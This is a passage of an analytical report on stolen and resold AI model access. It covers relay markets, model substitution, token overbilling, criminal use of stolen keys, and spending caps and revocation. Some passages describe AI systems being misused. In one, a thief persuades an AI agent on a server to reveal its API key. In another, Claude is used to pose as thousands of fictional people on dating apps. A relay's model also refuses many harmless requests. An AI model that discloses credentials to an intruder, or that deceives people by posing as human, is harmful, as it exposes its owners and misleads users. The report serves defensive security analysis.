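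Relay users' need for access is hard to separate from their wish to pay less. In the online discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a user in China calls relays a lifeline because Anthropic has been blocking people who disguise their location. Another participant asks whether that user would really pay full price if Anthropic allowed it, when relays charge a tenth as much. If Anthropic opened the Chinese market, it would probably win over companies that need reliable service and proper invoices, but the lower price would still give many individuals a reason to use relays.

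The market is large enough to have price-comparison sites and affiliate schemes. Lenhard estimates that the ten busiest relays he tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month, though one customer can account for many visits. Okta found that Chinese-language services seemed more numerous and much larger than English-language ones.

### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Two studies have compared relays' answers with those of the official services. Between September and December 2025, one of them, *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three of the 17 relays it had identified. It asked eight models the same questions through each relay and through the official service, and used a program that guesses which model wrote an answer from its characteristic responses. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 (46 per cent) failed this identity check. The program was right 96 per cent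 of the time on models the researchers ran themselves, so error alone can't explain that many failures.

However, the study's most quoted result, Gemini 2.5's poor medical score through relays, is not good evidence of swapped models, because the model's answers passed the identity check at all three relays. The researchers suggest that the relays may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off, which would save money.

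Two relays failed the identity check for GPT-5 because the program identified their model as GLM-4-9B, a small free model. Yet their model scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and a model that small should have done far worse. The program may have named the wrong model, or the relays may have sent only some requests to a cheaper one.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays. For each model, the study used 25 questions that the model could answer but cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. Relays that passed on the real model should have scored about as well as the official service.

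Seven of the ten cheap relays had at least one model that performed significantly differently from the real one, compared with two of the ten relays that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not established. In the worst case, a relay's Opus 5 answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the real Opus 5. *Real Money, Fake Models* found no link between price and quality, but it compared only three relays and could easily have missed a link.

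Answers that differ from the official service's don't prove that a relay swapped the model. One relay's Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one, and the difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers left refusals out. Extra instructions from the relay could cause these refusals. The sample excludes much of the Chinese market, because every relay the researchers added after the first few had to have an English website and accept cards or PayPal.

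Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 relay-model combinations they retested, nine showed a difference both times, five only the first time and two only the second. One relay that had passed now sometimes answered as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered correctly. It may have started sending part of its traffic to an older model.

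Relays can also overcharge by counting too many tokens. For a question that the official service counted as 36 input tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. The relays may have added hidden instructions to each request or simply inflated the count. Most of the extra tokens were of a cheaper type, used for text the provider had recently processed. The researchers could check the account balance at one of these relays, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

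### Why buyers are easy to cheat

A customer can confirm that a relay works by making a small trial payment, but a good answer to an easy question reveals very little about which model wrote it. Differences between models may appear only in difficult work where the customer doesn't know the right answer.

The document summary costs 7.2 cents at the official price, and a relay might sell it for 0.72 cents. If the relay uses fake accounts that cost it five cents per dollar of credit, running the real model costs 0.36 cents and leaves 0.36 cents of profit. If it secretly substitutes a small model that can write a passable summary for 0.1 cents, its profit rises to 0.62 cents and it needs fewer accounts of any kind.

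This is another market for lemons, like the one in stolen credit cards, because an honest relay has higher costs than a dishonest one but can't easily charge more. Some relays now display "model verification passed" badges, and independent sites offer to test relays. A badge that a relay awards itself is weak evidence, and a relay that recognises a tester's questions could pass by sending only those to the real model.

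A relay that substitutes a cheaper model for only some answers is especially hard to catch. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company. Their test detected the substitution in only 4 per cent of simulations when the relay replaced a quarter of the answers, and in 78 per cent when it replaced half. The test also requires answers from the official service for comparison, which many customers in China can't get.

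Wanting repeat business should discourage relays somewhat from cheating customers, but they can close at any time. Four of the 17 relays in *Real Money, Fake Models* had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. KOCPC, a technology site, describes relays that build a reputation with genuine models, switch to cheaper ones once enough customers have paid in advance, and then disappear with the balances.

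### What happens to customers' prompts

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a relay can read anything an agent's tools return. An AI provider's promise not to keep prompts doesn't cover the relay's own records.

It's much harder to show that a relay keeps or sells users' conversations, because it can store them without changing the answers. Qian found collections of Claude's reasoning, with no clear origin, on a public data-sharing site. They could have come from relays, but anyone with an ordinary Claude account could also have made them.

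The best evidence that some relays examine customers' data is still the study of 428 services that caught a few misusing credentials. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the study also found nine services inserting malicious code into answers, and that most of the 428 came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 answers, but the two results are compatible. If 9 in 428 relays insert malicious code, a sample of 20 relays would contain fewer than one that does, on average.

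A relay that takes cloud credentials from its customers' prompts could use them to run models for other customers. It would then be reselling access it had stolen from its own customers.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* also cites measurements of 39 resellers that found signs that apparently separate services shared accounts. A customer's prompt may therefore pass through several businesses, any of which could keep a copy.

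### Fake accounts or stolen keys

A stolen key gives a relay far more use than a fake account or free credits. The table compares how much use a relay can get from one account or key, and what the relay would earn by selling that use at a tenth of the official price. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes the $600,000 theft from an organisation that tests AI.

| Source | Use at official prices | Relay's income | Number needed for $1 million of use |
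|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's free credit | $5 | $0.50 | 200,000 |
| Amazon's basic credit | $100 | $10 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic's startup credit | $25,000–100,000 | $2,500–10,000 | 10–40 |
| Google's startup credit | Up to $350,000 | Up to $35,000 | 3 or more |
| Key stolen from the testing organisation | $600,000 | $60,000 | 2 |
| Keys in the Jet Night case | Nearly $1 million | Nearly $100,000 | About 1 theft |

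These thefts are extreme cases, and a relay benefits fully from a stolen key only if it has enough customers to use it up before someone revokes it. For Poison Claude's 872 users to run up $1 million in eight hours, each would have to use about $1,150 worth on average. A small relay may therefore do just as well with a steady supply of $100 accounts. It also loses less when a provider bans one.

Fake accounts may last longer than hijacked ones because they have no owner to notice strange charges. One seller made this argument to Okta while offering a "created" account at the AI video company for $40. The seller had a history of cheating customers and was lying about what the account included, so the claim is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. However, a provider that recognises one fake account may find thousands with the same payment card or sign-up pattern. Even an undetected account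 is useless to the relay once its credit runs out, unless someone pays for more.

The legal risk is probably lower with fake accounts too. The owner of a stolen key has a reason to call the police, and Microsoft sued the alleged members of Storm-2139 partly under computer-fraud law. Opening accounts under false names can also be fraud, but each provider loses little on each account and may prefer to ban it. In its post about the 24,000 accounts, Anthropic announced better detection and stricter checks but no lawsuit. This advantage disappears if the relay pays with stolen cards, since the cardholders are then victims. Relays in China also break rules on registering AI services, though Qian says that the authorities leave most small ones alone and that the risk grows with the size of the business.

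A relay would therefore tend to choose fake accounts when credits are generous, sign-up is easy and it has a modest number of customers. Stolen keys become more attractive when the relay needs a lot of capacity quickly or when providers make new accounts expensive to create.

Closing one source can shift demand to the other. Suppose accounts with $100 of credit cost $5 each. A relay can get $10,000 of use from 100 of them for $500, so it has little reason to pay a thief more than $500 for a key that provides the same amount. Now suppose identity checks add $25 to the cost of each account. That amount is plausible because Qian reports that verified iris scans for Worldcoin, which uses them to confirm that people are real, sold for under $30. The 100 accounts would then cost $3,000, but the relay would earn only $1,000 by selling their use at a tenth of the official price. It would have to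 stop buying these accounts and could pay a thief up to $1,000 for the key.

The most a relay would sensibly pay a thief for a key can also fall. If owners revoked the key after $1,000 of use instead of $10,000, the relay could get the same use from ten of the original $5 accounts, so it would sensibly pay at most $50 instead of $500.

Lenhard expects identity checks at Anthropic and other providers to push abuse towards companies that build products on their models, such as those with free trials or open chatbots. He calls this a hunch. Relays could also respond by raising prices. The $30 account would break even if the relay charged 30 per cent of Anthropic's official price, which would still be a large discount for customers. Or relays could keep their prices and send more requests to cheaper models, and many customers would not notice.

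## Stolen model access used to run cyberattacks

A relay's owner earns the same whether a customer uses the model for homework or to attack a bank, and seldom has a reason to ask. Some criminals, though, use stolen access themselves to help them break into other organisations, while the key's rightful owner pays for the usage.

### What Bitsight found on criminal forums

The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one seller was advertising MONST3R-AI, a tool that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. The seller doesn't provide a model, so buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys.

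Bitsight saw the tool advertised but did not observe an attack. The seller's own dashboard claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, or about five per machine, which Bitsight could not verify. Some of the findings may be trivial or wrong, but Bitsight thinks the tool would be effective even if only a small share were accurate. It also expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically to run tools like this one, though Pogorelec describes no such sale.

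It is also unclear from the advertisement whether the person using the keys is the one who stole them, since the tool's buyer could have stolen the keys or bought them. The tool's seller might not deal in stolen access, just as infostealer developers might not steal logins themselves.

Buyers of MONST3R-AI can set a spending limit. Someone using a stolen key has no need to save money, so the limit may be meant to keep the key's owner from noticing. If so, these users would fit the prediction of quiet use better than relays do. But the limit would also suit buyers who pay for their own keys.

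### What Sysdig saw on an open server

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder Sysdig watched. On 12 June 2026 the intruder, apparently in Hyderabad, India, connected a hacking tool to an AI server that its owner had left open to the internet. They used the server for eight and a half hours, then returned two days later for another six and a half. Clark concludes that one party found and used the server and did not resell it.

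Several details weaken this case as evidence about stolen access. The intruder did not need a stolen key, and the server's owner did not pay per request. Every target was a practice system, and the intruder had apparently built some of them. Clark acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, although using someone else's server without permission is still illegal.

Clark also mentions an attack from May in which an AI agent reached an internal database. The model ran where Sysdig couldn't see it, so it is unclear whether the attacker had stolen the AI access. Sysdig's other case involved unauthorised model use but no known hacking victim, so neither case confirms that stolen model access was used to hack someone.

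A third case more clearly shows the same attackers taking model access and using it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent to seize models left open on the internet, then used those models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. But again, they started with exposed models instead of stolen keys.

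### Attackers who used the keys they stole

The best evidence of attacks run with stolen keys comes from Anthropic, which described three cases in September 2026. In one, an attacker spent three weeks using a key taken from a software vendor. Anthropic suspects the attacker was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it.

| Attacker | Source of the keys | Known use |
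|---|---|---|
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | A victim's software suppliers | About three weeks of attacks, including one on a French retail chain |
| French-speaking activist, working alone | Public software packages | A month of attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks |
| Russian-speaking extortion group | An AI vendor's testing system | Further attacks on the vendor and on unrelated targets |

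The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and ran the whole campaign on stolen keys. The extortion group's system switched to the vendor's keys automatically as soon as it had them. In all three cases, whoever stole the access also used it, contrary to the first prediction.

Anthropic was unusually likely to find cases like these, because attackers who use Claude to steal keys expose both the theft and the later use to Anthropic. If they bought the keys on a forum instead, Anthropic would probably see only the use. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical.

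Anthropic says that attackers buy keys from brokers, but it gives no example. Its clearest example of a sale involves a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that pretended to be a cheap Claude reseller. The group sent its customers' requests to a different model, stole their Claude logins with malware and sold the logins to other resellers, which makes this a full two-role market. Anthropic publishes no prices for this case. It also gives no dates for the thefts or sales, so the hand-off time is unknown.

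### How much of the use is hacking

Attacks are probably a small part of all use of stolen and resold access. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that even for criminals, AI mostly speeds up routine work such as writing phishing messages, translating, fixing code and sorting stolen data. The ShinyHunters affiliate's key was also used partly for ordinary programming, although the program was a shop for stolen payment cards. Bitsight found that forum posts mentioning AI agents and related subjects rose 67 per cent over its study period, but this doesn't show that more people were using agents.

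Anthropic doesn't publish the number of requests behind its three attack cases, but it does give a message count for a case of role-play. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that claimed all their users were human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, or roughly 169,000 messages a day. The studio got its access through Chinese resellers, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of that access, if any, came from stolen keys.

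Ordinary programming is probably a larger use than role-play, given the size of the Chinese relay market that Qian described for ChinaTalk. But nobody outside the relays has counted how many requests are for code.

Among the known purposes, copying models has the largest count. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly through fraudulent accounts. Apart from copying, the evidence of volume is best for the dating apps, because Anthropic knows both how many messages there were and what they were for. For the biggest known bursts of requests on stolen keys, such as the 500,000 in the Jet Night case, there is no public information about what the users wanted.

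### Using a model in someone else's name

Stolen access gives an attacker free computing and also hides their identity, because the provider's records show the activity under the account owner's name. Anthropic calls this "cover". The French-speaking activist rotated between stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. This cover works only against the provider and the owners, since the organisation under attack sees the attacker's machines, not the AI account behind them.

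Stolen model access can be hard to notice when the owner is already a heavy user. METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lost about $600,000 of credits to a thief who used a stolen key for three weeks from March 2026. Its staff did not notice at first because their own tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. METR doesn't say what the thief used the models for.

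Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts. Someone who steals such a customer's key may get the same privacy, which would leave investigators with less to examine. Anthropic reports that researchers linked to hostile states have abused these arrangements, though it doesn't say that they used stolen keys.

Stolen access also lets people use services that would otherwise refuse them. Sysdig reported in 2024 that people were selling stolen access to users banned by AI providers and to buyers in sanctioned countries. Someone who loses an account for attempting an attack can continue with a stolen key, and the provider may then suspend the key's owner.

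Pogorelec's claim that running MONST3R-AI on stolen keys sidesteps the provider's safety training seems too strong, because the model behind a stolen key has the same training as before and should refuse the same requests. The thief avoids identity checks and the penalty for breaking the rules. A stolen key would give the thief a model that refuses fewer requests only if the key's owner had permission to use one with fewer safeguards.

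### The resale value of an approved customer's login

Anthropic lets approved organisations use cyber abilities in Claude Mythos 5.2 that it withholds from the public, which could make those organisations' credentials much more valuable to a thief. Someone who can buy a public model legally has no reason to pay more than the official price for stolen access, and relays usually charge far less. The official price wouldn't limit what buyers pay for a model they can't get legally, so the price of stolen access would depend on what they could do with it.

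Suppose a ransomware group believes Mythos would raise its chance of collecting a $500,000 ransom by five percentage points. Access would then be worth up to $25,000 to the group, even if it used only $1,000 of tokens. A relay that charges a tenth of the official price would earn $100 from the same use of a public model.

The relay trade in China gives this argument some support. A participant in the discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* calls it the "natural endgame" of bans on AI services there. However, most relay customers want cheap help with ordinary work and aren't affected by approval requirements for hacking abilities, so the market for stolen Mythos access would be much smaller.

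Buyers also have substitutes. Bitsight found skilled forum members turning to downloadable models, which they can run without a provider watching and sometimes alter to remove the safety training. One reseller offered access to the Chinese model GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, less than 5 per cent of the official price. A criminal would pay extra for Mythos only if it could do things these models can't. Many couldn't use those extra capabilities, since Sophos found forum members asking one another how to set up ordinary AI tools.

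The main counterargument is that a short customer list makes misuse easier to see. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that Anthropic limited the first version, Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies. A provider with 40 customers can learn where each one normally works from and call if something changes. A relay would struggle to collect enough credentials to pool, and hundreds of customers on one account would produce very odd traffic.

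A thief would therefore do better to sell quietly to a single buyer. Such a sale would resemble the trade in exclusive access to company networks more than the relay business, because it would involve a high price, a named victim and a buyer who needs to trust the seller. But a buyer who expected the provider to notice the theft within a day would pay much less than $25,000.

David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos and that a leak was "bound to happen". Approved customers use Mythos to look for security flaws, so an intruder doing the same may not stand out. METR's experience suggests that a thief can go unnoticed for weeks when the legitimate use is itself unusual, although METR was using free credits and had no bill to alert it.

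Governments can also reduce the value of stolen access without meaning to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic in June to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, and that Anthropic disabled both for every customer in response. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic began restoring Mythos to selected organisations about two weeks later. During the shutdown, a stolen Mythos login would have been useless even if the theft had gone undetected.

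### Known attempts to reach restricted models

There is little evidence that criminals trade this kind of access. Public reports from 2026 describe one group that used a restricted model without permission, and the group apparently neither bought nor sold the access.

That group met in a private Discord chat and gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location. Bloomberg reported that the group used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks. According to Information Security Buzz, a member said the group was interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them".

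The group still had access about two weeks later, when Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the intrusion. That wording doesn't show whether Anthropic had already noticed. The group's continued access is some evidence against the idea that misuse is discovered quickly when a model has few customers. But the group got in through a contractor's systems, which Anthropic may have watched less closely than its customers' accounts, and people who are only experimenting are harder for a provider to notice than people attacking a company.

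Other intruders tried to get model access and failed. The Russian-speaking extortion group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. In May, someone warned METR that apparently financially motivated hackers were targeting it and might want access to frontier models. METR holds credentials for unreleased models and for models without the usual safeguards, but it keeps these separate from its credentials for public models. It believes the hackers reached no sensitive information. These hackers may have been the same extortion group, so the two cases may not be separate evidence of demand.

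Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. It also saw no attempt to copy Mythos by the Chinese companies that were copying its other models. Both findings are consistent with restricted access working, but also with Anthropic having missed some misuse. They also predate Mythos 5.2.

No public report documents a sale of stolen Mythos credentials. An advertisement alone would not prove that a sale took place, because resellers often substitute one model for another. A buyer could test the seller's claim by asking the model to do something that Fable refuses to do, but a downloadable model without safety training might also comply.

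## Spending limits, revocation and the value of late detection

The third prediction was that much of the harm happens late enough that detecting the theft after several days still helps. On a metered account, whether this holds depends on how fast the thief spends and what would have stopped the spending if nobody had noticed.

### A simple model of the loss

If a thief spends r dollars an hour, and the owner takes d hours to notice and v more hours to revoke the access, the loss is:

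L = r × (d + v), up to any cap

Suppose a relay sends $5,000 worth of requests an hour through one stolen key and would continue for ten days if not stopped. The owner needs an hour to revoke the key after noticing the theft. The table shows this relay with no spending cap and with a cap of $1,000 a day. It also shows a slow thief who spends $2 an hour, too little to trigger an alert. Each theft starts just after midnight.

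| Thief | Noticed after 2 hours | Noticed after 3 days | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast relay, no cap | $15,000 | $365,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Fast relay, daily cap | $1,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Slow thief | $6 | $146 | $480 |

Detecting the theft after three days avoids 60 to 70 per cent of the loss in every row, but the saving is $835,000 in the first row and $334 in the last. The percentages are based on a theft that would otherwise last ten days. If the relay switched to another key after eight hours, the uncapped loss would be $40,000, and detection after three days would save nothing.

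If the cap were $1,000 a month instead of $1,000 a day, the relay would reach it in 12 minutes. Detecting the theft after an hour would then save no more money than detecting it after a week, unless a new month began in between. A thief who got the key late on 31 August could use up the August and September allowances that night.

By contrast, a mailbox owner who removes a fraudster the day before a false $50,000 invoice goes out avoids the whole loss. Late detection looked useful in the 2020 mailbox study because phishing often started more than three days after the break-in.

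### How fast a stolen key can spend

Providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, and this limits r. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the Start tier, the lowest standard one, can send Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 input tokens a minute and receive 100,000 output tokens. At the model's prices, that comes to:

0.5 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $8 a minute, or $480 an hour

The Start tier has a cap of $500 a month, which a thief could use up in just over an hour. Scale, the highest standard tier, has token limits eight times higher and a cap of $200,000. A thief spending $3,840 an hour would take about 52 hours to reach that cap, so an owner who noticed on the second day could still save some of the money.

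These figures are for one model, and a thief could spend faster by using several at once, since most of the newer ones have separate limits. Even so, if the Jet Night theft lasted only eight hours, the spending rate was $125,000 an hour, more than 30 times the Scale rate for Fable 5.2. That is another reason to suspect that the theft lasted longer, though a large company could have negotiated higher limits.

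Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's use can grow above its recent peak. This would slow a relay that suddenly sent all its traffic through a little-used key. But the allowance rises each minute as requests succeed, so the limit gives the owner a little more time without stopping the theft.

### Hard caps and alerts

Some spending controls stop requests, while others only send a warning:

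| Service | By default | What the customer can add | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly limit that OpenAI sets | Hard monthly limit for the organisation or a project | Short, but no figure given |
| Anthropic | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month; no cap on the Custom tier | Lower monthly limit for the organisation or a workspace | No figure given |
| Google's Gemini API | $250 to $100,000 or more a month | Monthly limit for a project | About 10 minutes |
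| Amazon Bedrock | Alerts about unusual spending | Budget with an action that blocks use | Up to 24 hours |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that requests continue after an alert and that customers have to switch on the hard limit themselves. The hard limit returned only on 22 July 2026, according to Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*. Before that, OpenAI's help text said a project budget "does not enforce a hard cap on spending", according to a user in the forum discussion *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. An owner who set a budget then may still have only an alert.

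Google's default caps have a different weakness, which is that stolen use might raise them. Google's *Billing* explains that customers move up automatically to a higher cap once they have paid enough and their account is old enough. The top tier requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first one. The published criteria don't exclude payments for stolen use. A long-standing customer who had paid $900 might therefore qualify after Google charged the card for another $100 of stolen use, and the cap would rise from $2,000 to at least $20,000.

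A lower project limit would still apply, but the customer has to set it. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, customers are responsible for any overspending during the ten-minute delay. For the $5,000-an-hour relay, ten minutes of overspending would come to about $830.

New Gemini customers usually pay in advance, so their balance caps their spending unless they have turned on automatic top-ups. They can also set a monthly limit on these top-ups.

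Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, leaves more of the work to the customer. *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, a guide on Amazon's cloud support site, AWS re:Post, tells customers to attach an action to each budget because alerts alone don't stop spending. The action may still come too late. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains that Amazon's budgets rely on billing data that can be 24 hours old. The fast relay could spend $120,000 in that time.

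AWS (2026) extended its automatic alerts for unusual spending to Claude and other outside companies' models on Bedrock in August 2026. The alerts require no setup but don't block anything. Amazon's activity logs record a request to a model within minutes, much sooner than its bills do. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that customers can build to cut off individual users. The cutoff takes about an hour if the system relies on billing reports and is almost immediate if it relies on request logs.

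### What victims lost, and how quickly

Okta cites three recent losses: nearly $1 million, $25,000 and METR's $600,000. It doesn't say how long the $25,000 theft lasted, so we can't tell whether earlier detection would have helped. Other victims have reported both how much they lost and over what period.

Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a software business that normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* is about Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant who had left a key in a published project. The thief also got past a $1,400 spending cap. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose Amazon bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. The agency's stolen keys could use any model on Bedrock, though its chatbot needed only a cheap one. In the forum post *Unexpected Gemini API Billing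 Spike*, a developer describes charges on a key created during a Google training session.

| Victim | Loss | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software business | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,715 |
| Jesse Davies | About $18,400 | Overnight | Unknown |
| Three-person agency | $14,000 | One day | $583 |
| METR | About $600,000 in credits | Three weeks | $1,190 |
| Developer at the training session | $6,909 | About a month | $10 |

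In the first three cases, detection after three days would not have prevented the losses in the table. The software business lost as much in two days as it would normally have spent in 38 years. Late detection could still have prevented further charges if the thefts had continued, but by then the bill might already have ruined a small company.

METR's thief spent at a similar rate to the one who robbed the software business, but continued for three weeks. If METR had stopped the theft after three days, it would have kept about $514,000 of the credits, assuming steady use. This case is the best evidence from a stolen AI key that late detection can prevent most of a large loss. METR also could not set a spending limit on that key at the time.

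The training-session key was also used heavily, for more than a billion requests, but 99 per cent failed with an error that usually means a customer has exceeded a usage limit. The bill grew slowly enough that detection on the third day would have prevented about 90 per cent of it. Cautious thieves are harder to find. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) warns that "low and slow" use may not trigger billing alerts. Victims are also more likely to publicise a sudden $82,000 bill than an extra $50 a month, so the known cases probably overstate how quickly the typical thief spends.

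An attentive owner may still learn of the theft late. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil reports that Google's automatic warning came two hours after an attack that cost $14,000, and that the billing data took ten hours to appear. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a developer who was charged $3,000 and, five minutes later, another $5,000. The developer shut down the API within minutes and reported having set spending caps, but the charges still reached $10,138. Because charges can lag behind use, much of that amount may have been run up before the first alert arrived.

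### Who pays for the theft

A victim who leaked the key may have to rely on the provider's goodwill for a refund. Google's support staff told the developer in *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike* that any use not caused by Google's own error is technically "valid usage", but referred the case to a specialised team. Google told the developer in The Register's report that it had found no evidence of fraud, and it had not refunded them when the article appeared. Victims who are refunded quickly have less reason to complain in public, so public complaints probably make refunds look rarer than they are.

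Bills can be negotiated. InfoQ reports that Amazon reduced one from $6,531 to $1,894, but the customer's own AI agent had rented far too much computing power, so the case is weak evidence of how Amazon treats theft.

Customers whose keys were stolen from a hosting company can also turn to that company for compensation. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use after Railway's October breach. Maldonado (2026), in *Railway pagará 740.000 dólares por claves de IA robadas*, reports that Railway will pay, with separate refund arrangements for each AI provider. Zeabur's founder also promised to compensate customers, according to OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026), but Zeabur is now closing, so customers may find it hard to collect.

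In METR's case, the AI company that had donated the credits provided the computing for the thief's requests.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Truffle Security reported that 88 per cent of leaked Amazon keys were still active on the day they were checked, and Okta reported that 29 per cent of stolen Anthropic tokens were unexpired when checked. These figures don't measure how long a typical key lasts. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a group of keys from the day each one leaked, including those that owners cancelled within minutes.

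Leaked keys can keep working for months. LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after it leaked, and Okta notes that some JSON web tokens stay valid for months or years. Heavy use doesn't always lead to quick revocation. METR's thief had access for three weeks, and whoever used the training-session key had access for about a month.

An owner who finds a three-month-old leak should still revoke the key, even if the bills look normal, because the heavy use may not have started yet.

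### Ways to limit what a thief can do with a key

Automatic scanning works best on keys that programmers publish by mistake. GitHub can block an upload that contains a recognisable key, which is better than cancelling the key afterwards because criminals may try a public key within minutes. Scanning public code doesn't help with keys stolen from a private server or an infected computer. Scanners may also miss keys with no standard format, and someone has to cancel any key that the provider doesn't cancel automatically.

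Short-lived tokens limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft. If a token expires after an hour, the $5,000-an-hour relay can spend at most $5,000 with it. This limit doesn't hold if the thief also takes the longer-lived token used to get replacements, or still controls the machine that receives them.

Network restrictions limit a key to internet addresses its owner has approved. Unit 42 recommends them because they would stop a relay from using the key from its own servers. They don't stop an intruder who sends requests from one of the victim's machines, and they are inconvenient for staff who work from many places.

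Device-bound sessions tie a login to one device, so a token copied by an infostealer won't work on another computer. Okta reports that Chrome began supporting them on Windows in March 2026, but each website also has to adopt them. Device-bound sessions protect browser logins, not ordinary API keys, and malware still on the victim's computer may be able to use the session there. A related method, proof of possession, lets only the intended program use an access token. Okta expects device-bound sessions to make a measurable difference eventually, but infostealer developers found ways around an earlier Google defence that encrypted sensitive browser data.

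An owner can also limit which services a key can access. The Brazilian tyre shop had created its key for Google Maps and did not realise it also worked for Gemini. On 19 June 2026, nine days after the attack, Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini. The change protects people who leak a Maps key, but not those who leak a key meant for Gemini.

### Why cancelling one key may not be enough

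The thief in the METR case persuaded an AI agent on a researcher's server to reveal its API key, then added their own login key to the server. METR shut down the server, replaced every credential on it and removed the researcher's access. If METR had cancelled only the API key, the thief could have used the login key to return and steal the replacement.

Railway noticed its intruder after six and a half hours and replaced the stolen credential three and a half hours later. By then the intruder had copied the company's source code, which helped them find other weaknesses. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a second way in and reports that Railway did not fully remove the intruder until the next morning, 16 hours after replacing the credential. In the loss model, v therefore covers the time until all the intruder's access ends, not just the time to cancel the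 first key.

It can also take time to tell whether revocation has worked. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in the 20 minutes after they deleted all their keys. The keys may have kept working briefly, or the charges may have been for earlier use that was billed late.

Revoking a stolen key can protect its owner without reducing the total theft. If a relay spreads $5,000 of usage an hour evenly over ten stolen keys, each owner loses $500 an hour. When one owner revokes a key, the relay can send the same traffic through the other nine, and their owners then lose about $556 an hour each. The total falls only if the remaining keys reach their limits or the relay has to turn customers away.

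A bigger pool also makes each theft less noticeable. With 100 keys, each owner would lose $50 an hour, which might not trigger an alert at a company with large AI bills.

### What late detection can still do

An investigation that starts too late to save one owner's money may still protect others whose keys came from the same leak. If a relay uses ten stolen keys one after another for eight hours each, the first owner can't recover much by noticing the theft the next day. But tracing the leak could let several of the other nine owners cancel their keys before the relay reaches them.

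Railway did this on a large scale after finding that the intruder might have decrypted the stored settings of up to 1.85 per cent of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. In *Security Disclosure* (2026), Cooper told all users to replace their keys and reported asking AI providers to revoke every exposed key. Revocation could protect customers whose stolen keys had not yet been used, even if they had not detected the theft. The $740,000 loss averages $7.40 per potentially affected workspace, but many workspaces probably held no AI keys, so the average can't show how much loss the mass revocation prevented.

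Tracing a leak can also prevent another. METR traced the theft to the researcher's server, where a software fault had switched off the login check. METR suspects that the thief had been searching newly registered websites for badly protected AI tools. After the theft, METR restricted the use of its credentials on personal machines and added spending alerts where it could.

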